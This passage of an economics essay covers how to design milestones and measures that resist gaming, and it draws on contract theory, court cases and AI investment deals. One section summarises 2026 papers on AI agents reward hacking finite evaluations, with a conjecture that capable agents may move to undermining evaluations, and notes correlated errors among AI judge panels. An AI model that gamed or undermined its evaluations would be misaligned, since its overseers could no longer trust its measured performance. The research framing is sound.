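Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is lower still, at 0.59. A small cut from 0.68 does almost no harm, because the weight is still nearly right for the data, and it improves the data by reducing gaming. But the improved data would justify a weight of 0.74, so the foundation will be tempted to raise the weight, and laboratories that expect it to do so will go back to gaming. The foundation therefore has to commit to a lower weight than the improved data would justify.

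Most of the benefit comes from reaching the settling point. In this example, the average squared error is 1 with the naive weight, which is no better than ignoring the score. It falls to 0.32 at the settling point and 0.29 at the best weight. When quality and gaming skill are unrelated, the best weight is never more than about 21 percent below the settling point. So a foundation that re-estimates regularly but can't commit loses fairly little.

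Commitment can matter much more if the worst laboratories are the best at gaming. Their inflation narrows the gaps between laboratories' scores, so the foundation may do best with a weight above 1, which magnifies the small differences that remain. In one extreme case, re-estimating is barely better than ignoring the score, while the best committed weight is almost perfect.

A small funder may be unable to reduce gaming at all, since laboratories also inflate their scores for every other funder that uses those scores. Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) shows that showing a measure to more observers can make it less informative for those who already use it. A foundation that invents a good private measure therefore has some reason not to publish the results.

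The advice to use a lower weight can also reverse, because skill at preparing for a test may be useful in later work and the foundation might want to reward it. With the numbers above, the best weight is above the settling point once that skill makes up more than about 38 percent of what the foundation is looking for. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight make the related point in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) that gaming can improve a prediction if the people who find gaming easy also tend to have better outcomes.

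### Correcting a formula before anyone games it

Charles Goodhart has worked on how to anticipate gaming before it distorts the data. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a statistician who fits a formula to clean historical data and then publishes it. People who want a high prediction can inflate each of the measures the formula uses.

Suppose the formula puts a weight β_j on measure j, and inflating any measure by a costs ca²/2. Each person inflates measure j by β_j/c, which raises the prediction by β_j²/c. The total bias is

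(β_1² + β_2² + …)/c.

One heavy weight attracts more gaming than several light ones. With c = 1, weights of 3 and 1 produce a bias of 10, while weights of 2 and 2 produce 8. Statisticians often use *ridge regression*, which penalises the sum of squared weights, to stop a formula from fitting chance patterns in the data. In this model it also reduces gaming, because the bias depends on the same sum.

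The statistician can also remove the bias directly. When inflating a measure by one point costs everyone the same, everyone's prediction rises by the same amount, so the statistician can subtract that amount without changing the weights. In company accounts, the cost may depend instead on the percentage by which a firm inflates a figure. Larger firms then add more, so the weight itself has to fall. For example, if the weight from clean data is 1 and c is 2, the corrected weight is 0.73. Firms then inflate the figure by 37 percent, and because 0.73 × 1.37 is about 1, the prediction is correct again.

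Both corrections come from one procedure. For each candidate set of weights, the statistician works out how much gaming those weights would cause, adds it to the historical data, and then checks how well the weights predict. The usual method picks the weights that best fit the historical data without this adjustment, even though new data will include gaming once the formula is public.

Hennessy and Goodhart can remove the bias completely because they assume that the statistician knows the cost of gaming and that it is the same for everyone, as in the case of equal g in the example above. The waste remains, as it does in that case, because people still pay to inflate their figures even though the correction cancels the effect. The statistician has no reason to prevent this, because somebody else bears the cost.

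The costs of gaming are hard to find in old data, but an experiment can measure them. Björkegren and colleagues hired people to undermine parts of their model and recorded how much those people changed their behaviour at different levels of pay. A foundation could run a small test of a proposed milestone by paying an outside team to reach it without making a real discovery.

### Smaller rewards

A smaller bonus reduces gaming, but in the running example the laboratory won't do the work if the bonus is below 33.3. Suppose the laboratory can spend 7 on gaming to raise its chance of reaching the milestone by 0.2, whether or not it also works. Gaming is then worthwhile only if the bonus is above 35, so with any bonus between 33.3 and 35 the laboratory works and doesn't game.

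If gaming costs the laboratory 5, the laboratory gains from it at any bonus above 25. With a bonus of 33.3, the laboratory both works and games, and it reaches the milestone 70 percent of the time. The foundation then pays 23.3 on average instead of 16.7. Cutting the bonus to 25 would stop the gaming, but the laboratory would stop working before the bonus fell that far.

A smaller reward is therefore a good remedy only when improving the odds by gaming costs more than improving them by working. Otherwise, the foundation has to make gaming harder. Here, any change that raised the cost of gaming from 5 to 7 would be enough.

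### Linear pay instead of a threshold

A milestone pays all or nothing, so a laboratory just below the mark can gain the whole payment by gaming the measure slightly. Suppose the foundation pays 30 for a score of 10, and adding a points by gaming costs a². Any laboratory whose true score is between about 4.5 and 10 will inflate its reported score to exactly 10, and the foundation can't tell a laboratory with a true score of 5 from one with a 9. If the foundation pays 3 for each point instead, every laboratory adds 1.5 points, so the differences between their scores stay the same.

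Thresholds also give people a reason to shift work across a deadline. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites evidence that salespeople, executives and software vendors have distorted the timing of their decisions to exploit temporarily high rewards. It also quotes Holmström and Milgrom's objection that Mirrlees's scheme can perform badly if its assumptions are slightly wrong.

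Linear pay is more expensive, though, when the foundation can't fine the laboratory. In the earlier example with a normally distributed score, a bonus for scoring above 2 costs the foundation 11.7 on average. A constant rate for every point above zero costs 15.8, because it also pays for middling scores that an idle laboratory often gets. Linear pay also gives every laboratory a reason to game a little, including those that would have ignored a threshold far from their score.

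Several smaller milestones are a reasonable compromise. If the foundation splits the 30 into three payments of 10 at well-separated scores, no laboratory will add more than about 3.2 points to reach the next milestone, compared with 5.5 for the single payment.

### Several checks

Suppose a fake result gets past any one check half the time. If the foundation uses four checks and they fail independently, a fake gets past all of them about 6 percent of the time.

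That result depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose instead that a fifth of fakes exploit a weakness that all four checks share, and that each check catches 62.5 percent of the rest. Each check still catches half of all fakes, but now 22 percent get past all four. Adding more checks with the same weakness cannot bring that figure below 20 percent. A laboratory that learns about the weakness will aim for it, so gaming will let more fakes through than data from honest applicants would suggest.

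Some of the clearest measurements of shared errors come from AI models that act as judges of other models' answers. If every pair of n judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the panel is worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

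*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten model judges is worth about 3.5 independent votes. Using different model families, prompts or training runs didn't eliminate the errors the judges shared. Nobody was trying to fool these judges, and human reviewers may share fewer errors or more. Still, the results are a reason not to count each added checker as a full vote.

A foundation should therefore choose checks that would fail for different reasons, such as a replication by a second team and an audit of the raw data. Each extra check costs money and, like the confirmatory test, rejects some real results.

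Spreading payment over several measures also reduces gaming, even if no one is caught. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, suppose one formula pays only for patents and another pays only for published papers, with equal weight. Averaging the two formulas cuts total spending on gaming by half, because each measure's weight falls by half and spending on gaming it depends on the square of that weight. This is worth doing only if both measures are reasonably good evidence of quality.

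### Hidden and random criteria

In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study a whole subject if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. *U.S. News*, by contrast, published the formula for its rankings of American law schools. Ederer and colleagues describe schools that cut full-time places to raise their students' median test scores and created make-work jobs for graduates to improve their employment figures. Such cases show that people game a published formula, but not that hiding it would work better.

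Random selection helps when a funder can't check everything. Suppose a grant has four requirements, each costing the laboratory 2 to meet, and the foundation can check only one. If the laboratory knows which one, it will meet only that one. If the foundation picks at random and keeps the choice secret, the laboratory will meet all four as long as the penalty for failing the check is at least 8. The foundation then needs one inspection instead of four, but the penalty has to be four times as large, and limited liability may rule that out.

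Ederer and colleagues analyse a harder case, in which the principal can measure both of two tasks and hides only how much each will count. The principal needs both tasks done, but the agent finds one easier, and only the agent knows which. If a foundation openly pays the same rate for each, the laboratory does only the easier one. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve this, because a contract that pays enough extra for task 2 to interest a laboratory that dislikes it is even more attractive to one that prefers it. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of open, linear contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks, however slight their preferences.

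Instead, the foundation can announce that it will toss a coin after the work is done to decide which one of the tasks to pay for. A risk-averse laboratory will then do some of both, so that it gets paid either way. Suppose the harder task costs the laboratory 1.25 times as much per unit as the easier one. The table compares an open rate of 0.5 on both tasks with a rate of 1 on whichever task the toss selects.

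| Contract | Risk aversion | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Any | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin toss | None | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Coin toss | 4 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

So opacity works in this model only because the laboratory dislikes risk, and the foundation has to compensate it for bearing more. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract is better if any of the following is true:

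- The principal knows which task the agent finds easier. It can then simply pay more for the other one.
- The agent finds both tasks equally easy, so no private preference needs correcting.
- The agent isn't risk-averse enough for the coin toss to make it work on both tasks.
- The principal's need for balance is weaker than the agent's preference between the tasks.

In these cases, hiding the weights only adds risk. Hiding them works best when the agent has only a slight private preference between the tasks and is very risk-averse, the principal badly needs both tasks done, and the measures are precise. It might suit a small laboratory with two closely related tasks, but probably not a large drug company that can spread its risks over many projects.

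The comparison also covers only contracts that are linear after the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated open contract could provide the same incentives more cheaply, and an extension in an earlier version of their paper suggests a simple candidate. There, they let the principal choose which task to reward after seeing the results, and found that this was at least as good for the principal as the coin toss. A foundation that wanted to save money would always choose the task with the lower score, so it could announce from the start that it will pay on the lower of the two scores. This gives the laboratory the same incentive without secrecy. The case for hidden criteria is much stronger when the funder can't measure everything.

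### The order of tests

A foundation with two requirements can test for both at once or one after the other. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, find that the right choice depends on whether agents respond to the tests by improving or by faking. In their model, the principal cares above all about never accepting an unqualified agent.

Suppose first that agents make real changes to what is tested. A laboratory might adjust a compound to pass a potency test, then make it less potent in order to pass a safety test. It has then passed both tests, even though no version of the compound meets both requirements. The foundation can prevent this by testing the same batch for both at once. It can also set the pass marks at its true requirements, because any compound that passes meets them. Under mild conditions, testing in a random order works as well, since a laboratory that doesn't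 know which test comes first may find it safest to satisfy both together.

If agents only fake, the pass mark has to be higher than the true requirement. Suppose the foundation wants a quality of at least 50, passing is worth 10 to the laboratory, and each fake point costs 2. A laboratory will fake up to 5 points, so the pass mark should be 55. A laboratory at 49 would have to spend 12 to pass and doesn't bother, while one at 52 spends 6 and passes. The stricter mark keeps out unqualified laboratories, but it makes some qualified ones fake to pass.

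With two requirements, strict pass marks can also exclude qualified laboratories that find it too hard to fake their way past both tests at once. Qiu and Shan show that the best response is to keep the strict marks and give the tests one at a time in a known order. A laboratory can then prepare for each test separately, which makes faking easier and lets more qualified laboratories through. Random or simultaneous testing combined with strict marks would be harsher than necessary. If the foundation can let laboratories choose between two suitably designed sequences, it can accept every qualified laboratory and no unqualified one.

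These results hold only if the principal knows what faking costs. If the foundation in the example thinks a fake point costs 2 when it costs 1, laboratories will fake up to 10 points, and any laboratory above 45 will be able to reach the pass mark of 55. Testing one batch for everything at once doesn't require this estimate, so it is more dependable when the laboratory can change the product between tests.

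### Applications to AI agents

Several 2026 papers apply this theory to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, but their proofs hold only under specific assumptions. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, shows that if check k catches a false claim of success with probability s_k, the chance that the claim escapes every check is the product of the terms (1 − s_k). The proof assumes that the checks are independent, which the panels of AI judges were not, and that an agent doesn't learn to evade them. It doesn't limit the share of accepted claims that are false, which depends on how many claims were false to begin with. Su reports that the proposed system reduced gaming from 33 to 12 percent, but only in a simulation. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that an agent with limited resources will put too little into aspects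 of quality that nobody evaluates, provided that its behaviour responds to the evaluation. This is Holmström and Milgrom's result in a new setting. They also prove that the evaluated share of quality falls toward zero as an agent gets more tools, but only if pairs of tools keep creating new aspects of quality and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They conjecture, but don't prove, that sufficiently capable agents will move from gaming an evaluation to undermining it. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) derives the best weights for the items in an AI benchmark. When the items don't interact, noisier items get less weight, much as in Holmström's formula for a single noisy task, but the derivation assumes that the designer knows how each item responds to developers' effort.

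## Writing the milestone and judging whether it was met

In the models so far, everyone agrees on whether the laboratory reached the milestone. In a real contract, the two sides have to write the milestone down, and someone has to decide later whether it was met. A narrow milestone, such as passing a named test by a set date, leaves little to argue about but may omit much of what the foundation wants. A broad standard, such as a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to develop a cure, covers more but is easier to dispute.

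Suppose perfect incentives would create a surplus of 100. A narrow milestone at an angle of 45 degrees to value, on Baker's measure of alignment, would create 50. A broad standard would create 90 if a court always applied it correctly. The broad standard is then better if disputes cost the two sides together less than 40 per project on average. If one project in five ends in a dispute, that allows an average cost of up to 200 per dispute.

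The contract also has to settle who decides. There are four common arrangements:

| What settles the matter | What it can cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An objective event | Only what the parties could define in advance | Circumstances change and the wording doesn't |
| An expert panel | Standards too technical or vague for a court | The parties can still fight over the question they put to the panel |
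| The principal's own judgement | Anything the principal can see | The principal saves money by judging harshly |
| A right to terminate | Anything the principal can see | It can end the work but can't reward success |

When a panel decides whether a broad standard has been met, its vote is an objective event that a court can verify, even if the court can't tell whether the discovery is real.

### When a promised bonus is credible

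A foundation that relies on its own judgment of the work can reward achievements that nobody could prove in court. But once the work is done, it can keep the whole bonus by calling a success a failure. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) works out when an agent, here the researcher, should trust a principal, here the foundation, to pay a promised bonus. It assumes that the two expect to deal with each other every year, and that the agent will never again rely on the principal's promises after one is broken.

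Suppose for now that a broken promise ends the relationship. Let V(b) be what the relationship earns the principal each year when the bonus is b, and let r be the principal's annual discount rate. Paying the bonus preserves future earnings worth V(b)/r today, so the principal will pay only if

V(b)/r ≥ b, which means V(b) ≥ rb.

In Baker and colleagues' main example, with amounts multiplied by 100, a success is worth 100 to the foundation. The laboratory chooses its probability of success, a, at a cost of 300a², and could earn 2 elsewhere. The foundation sets a fixed payment, here a fee from the laboratory, that makes the laboratory just willing to sign. A bonus of b leads the laboratory to choose a = b/600, which gives

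V(b) = b/6 − b²/1200 − 2.

The ideal bonus is 100, which earns the foundation 6.3 a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, rb is 5, which is below 6.3, so the promise is credible. At 7 percent, rb is 7, so the foundation would break the promise, and the largest credible bonus falls to 89. At 10 percent, no bonus is credible, so the laboratory does no work.

The discount rate here also reflects the chance that the relationship will end anyway. If the foundation discounts the future at 5 percent and has a 5 percent chance each year of closing its programme, the effective rate is 0.10/0.95, or 10.5 percent. In this example, that small chance of closure is enough to make the promise no longer credible. A promise attached to a one-off grant is even less credible, unless other laboratories would hear that the foundation had broken it.

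The same condition changes the ranking of milestones in the running example. Suppose the foundation repeats the project every year, judges success itself and has a discount rate of 10 percent. The original bonus of 33.3 costs it 16.7 a year on average, and it must also gain at least 3.3 a year from the relationship for its promise to pay to be credible. The work therefore has to be worth at least 20 a year. The harder milestone costs only 12.5 a year on average, but its bonus of 125 is more tempting to withhold. The foundation must gain at least another 12.5 a year from the relationship, so the work has to be worth at least 25.

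### How a better measure can undermine a promise

Many employers use both a measure and judgement to set pay. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, paid its workers by the piece and added a bonus based on managers' views of their cooperation, innovation and dependability. According to Baker and colleagues, that bonus was half of a worker's pay in a typical year.

The two kinds of pay affect each other, because a principal with a good measure can break its promise and carry on paying by the measure alone. The condition for a credible bonus then becomes

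V(b, β) − V(β*) ≥ rb,

where β is the bonus on the measure and V(β*) is what the principal could earn by paying on the measure alone. The table applies Baker and colleagues' formulas to the example above with a discount rate of 8 percent.

| Share of first-best surplus from the measure alone | Largest credible bonus for judged success | Bonus on the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no measure) | 69 | 0 |
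| 10% | 72 | 3 |
| 24% | 74 | 6 |
| 33% | 56 | 15 |
| 50% | 8 | 46 |
| 60% | 0 | 60 |

Below 24 percent, the measure is too poor to support a contract by itself, so a principal that breaks its promise loses the whole relationship. Improving the measure makes that relationship more valuable. Above 24 percent, a better measure mainly improves the contract the principal can fall back on after breaking its promise. Beyond 52 percent, the principal cannot make a credible promise based on judgement.

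This result assumes that a laboratory would still sign an enforceable contract with a foundation that had broken a promise to it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory might refuse. The foundation would then have no enforceable contract to fall back on, and a better measure would always make its promises more credible.

### Vague duties and termination rights in biotech

The drug company Warner-Lambert hired Ligand, a biotechnology firm, to develop a drug that Warner-Lambert would take through trials and sell. Bremzen and Castañeda Dower (2012), in *Almost Anonymous Implicit Contracting*, point out that the contract used ambiguous terms such as "good efforts" and gave Warner-Lambert generous rights to terminate. Neither company could fully see the other's work, so a court would have had trouble deciding whether Ligand's efforts were good, but Warner-Lambert could end the contract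 without proving anything.

The company's right to terminate the contract can replace part of a bonus. Suppose the running example has two identical stages, and the company can see idleness but can't prove it. Without a termination right, the company pays 16.7 per stage on average, or 33.3 in total. With a termination right, a laboratory that idles in the first stage loses the rent of 6.7 that it expects from the second. The first bonus can then fall from 33.3 to 11.1, because 0.3 × 11.1 + 6.7 = 10, and the total expected payment falls to 22.2.

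The laboratory has to believe that the company would leave if the laboratory idled and stay if it worked. It has reason to doubt that the company would leave when the company has nobody else to hire, since an idle year leaves the project as promising as before. Bergemann and Hege's investor faces this problem. The laboratory also has reason to doubt that the company would stay if the company may lose interest for its own reasons. If the company drops half of all projects however hard the laboratory works, the second stage is worth only 3.3 to the laboratory, and the first bonus has to rise to 22.

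In work summarised by Bremzen and Castañeda Dower, Josh Lerner and Ulrike Malmendier found a reason to give the company both a right to terminate and broad licensing rights. The company can then leave early and keep control of the research, which discourages the laboratory from spending time on other projects.

Bremzen and Castañeda Dower offer a different explanation for why such vague contracts work, one that doesn't require future dealings. Suppose a finished drug has a 30 percent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless. The company may privately learn whether the drug is valuable before the bonus is due. It needs the laboratory's help to bring the drug to market, and the laboratory will help only if it thinks the drug could sell. If the company doesn't pay, the laboratory concludes that the drug is worthless and stops helping. A company that has learned nothing would then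 lose a drug worth 30 on average, so it will pay a bonus of up to 30 minus its marketing costs.

In their data on biotech financing agreements, partners who knew each other less well relied more on terms that courts can't enforce. This fits their theory better than one based on reputation. But strangers may write vaguer contracts simply because they know less about each other's work.

### The Auris earnout

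Johnson & Johnson's contract to buy Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, combined narrow milestones with a broad duty. The facts below come from the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). In February 2019, J&J agreed to pay $3.4 billion upfront and up to $2.35 billion more as an *earnout*, the part of a company's price that depends on later milestones. Auris had two robots, iPlatform for general surgery and Monarch for reaching the lungs through the airways.

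| Milestone | Payment | Deadline (end of year) | Final result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPlatform: first general surgery clearance | $400 million | 2021 | No damages |
| iPlatform: four wider groups of procedures | $150 million each | 2023 | Damages |
| Either robot: a digestive-tract procedure | $150 million | 2023 | Damages |
| Monarch: urology | $100 million | 2020 | J&J's efforts were reasonable |
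| Monarch: soft tissue ablation | $100 million | 2022 | Efforts were reasonable, but damages for fraud |
| Two sales targets | $500 million each | 2022 and 2024 | No damages |

As in a drug licence, the buyer, J&J, did the remaining work and owed the payments, so it could gain by missing the milestones. The contract therefore required J&J to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the regulatory milestones. It defined these as the efforts J&J usually made for its own "priority medical device products" with similar potential. J&J could consider ten factors, including safety, regulatory difficulty and expected profit, but it could not act to avoid the earnout or let the cost of the payments influence its decisions.

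Soon after the sale closed, J&J made iPlatform compete with Verb, J&J's own robot. More than 80 Auris staff left their planned work to prepare a prototype for seven demanding operations. iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the two projects, although its own forecasts showed a delay. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separately, the chief financial officer replied that the figures looked better after considering "what will also happen with [the] contingent payment". J&J shelved iPlatform by the end of 2021 and never paid any of the earnout.

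Every regulatory milestone required "510(k) premarket notification", the FDA's route for devices similar to one already on the market. But in August 2019, the FDA told the companies that new surgical robots such as iPlatform could no longer use this route for their first clearance. They would need another, which turned out to be De Novo review, the route for novel devices.

Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled in September 2024 that J&J had broken the contract, and awarded just over $1 billion. It treated De Novo clearance as equivalent to 510(k) for the first milestone. The Supreme Court reversed that part in January 2026. It held that the contract named only one route and that the parties could have foreseen the change, since the FDA had warned Auris four months before the signing that 510(k) might be unavailable. J&J's own analysts had expected De Novo review to add only about sixty days,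 but the contract still required 510(k) clearance.

J&J still had to pursue the later iPlatform milestones, because once iPlatform had its first De Novo clearance, it could have served as the existing device for later 510(k) applications.

J&J argued that the ten factors allowed it to put commercial aims first. The Supreme Court held instead that J&J could use the factors to choose among reasonable routes to the milestones, but not to undermine the milestones. The comparison with "priority" products made it much easier to judge whether J&J had met this broad duty. J&J had one comparable robot, Velys, and had not put it through a contest, a merger or a change of regulatory strategy. J&J could also miss a milestone without breaching the duty. On Monarch's ablation milestone, it spent time trying to persuade the FDA that it didn't need a new trial. It failed and missed the deadline, but the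 courts still found its efforts reasonable.

To set damages, the Court of Chancery used the chances of success that the parties had estimated before the sale, 75 percent for the first milestone and 80 percent for the others:

- First milestone: 0.75 × $400 million = $300 million
- Five later milestones: 0.8 × $750 million = $600 million

The words "or any alternative pathway" might therefore have been worth $300 million to Auris's shareholders.

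These damages provide weaker incentives than they seem to. A buyer that tries honestly to reach the five later milestones expects to pay $600 million in earnouts. A buyer that sabotages them and is certain to lose in court also pays $600 million, before interest and legal fees, but saves the cost of the work. If it has an even chance of winning, it pays only $300 million on average. An efforts clause with damages of this kind works best when the buyer also wants the product for its own sake.

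The fraud concerned the $100 million milestone for ablation. During the negotiations, J&J's chief executive described the payment as so certain that it was effectively upfront, although J&J already knew that a patient in a related study had died and that the FDA was investigating. The courts awarded $60.9 million for the fraud. A seller who accepts a milestone in place of cash should therefore ask for the buyer's evidence about the chance of reaching it, and for a promise in the contract that the evidence is complete.

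The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders. J&J paid it, including interest, in January 2026, more than five years after the shareholders sued (*Form 10-Q*, 2026). The case involved 1.5 million documents, 78 days of depositions and 32 witnesses at trial. A broad duty can justify that expense for a contract worth billions, but not for most research grants. The shareholders also had unusually good evidence, including a finance chief's written reply about the value of missing the milestones.

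### A secret milestone in Amazon's deal with OpenAI

The parties to a contract can write a milestone that a court could verify and still keep its terms from the public. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI, followed by another $35 billion. According to Amazon's quarterly report, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), Amazon had to complete the second investment when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon could also buy the shares earlier. GeekWire found that the published contract calls the milestone trigger a "Mandatory Funding Event" but redacts its definition. The obligation would have expired at the end of 2028.

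The Verge and others speculated that the hidden event was *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), loosely AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The filings don't show this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the deal had no AGI clause. But Altman denied only that the deal would stop at AGI, so AGI might still trigger a payment.

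Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon had completed the whole investment by July 31, 2026. A machine-written summary of the same newspaper's reporting, 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), says that OpenAI had neither listed its shares nor reached the other milestone, which it describes as a major AI breakthrough. That description is weak evidence of what the redacted text contains. The summary attributes Amazon's decision to a change in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which had restricted OpenAI's use of Amazon's cloud services. If so, Amazon used its right to invest early, and nobody had to decide whether OpenAI had met the milestone.

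### Who decides when AGI has arrived?

For years, Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the attempts to define AGI precisely enough for a contract.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is close to what people care about, but a court would have to decide what counts as outperforming humans and which work is economically valuable. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI's systems had to be able to generate about $100 billion in profit for its early investors. Profit is easier to measure, but it depends on prices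 and competition as well as the technology. And because the systems only had to be able to generate the profit, the companies could still disagree about whether they had met the test before the profit was earned.

In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. They also set dates that limited how much depended on the panel's verdict. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, for example, would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

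OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again on April 27, 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies, which is the most natural reading, although the companies haven't published the full contract. If so, the payments and the licence no longer depend on anyone deciding when AGI has arrived, because both now end on fixed dates.
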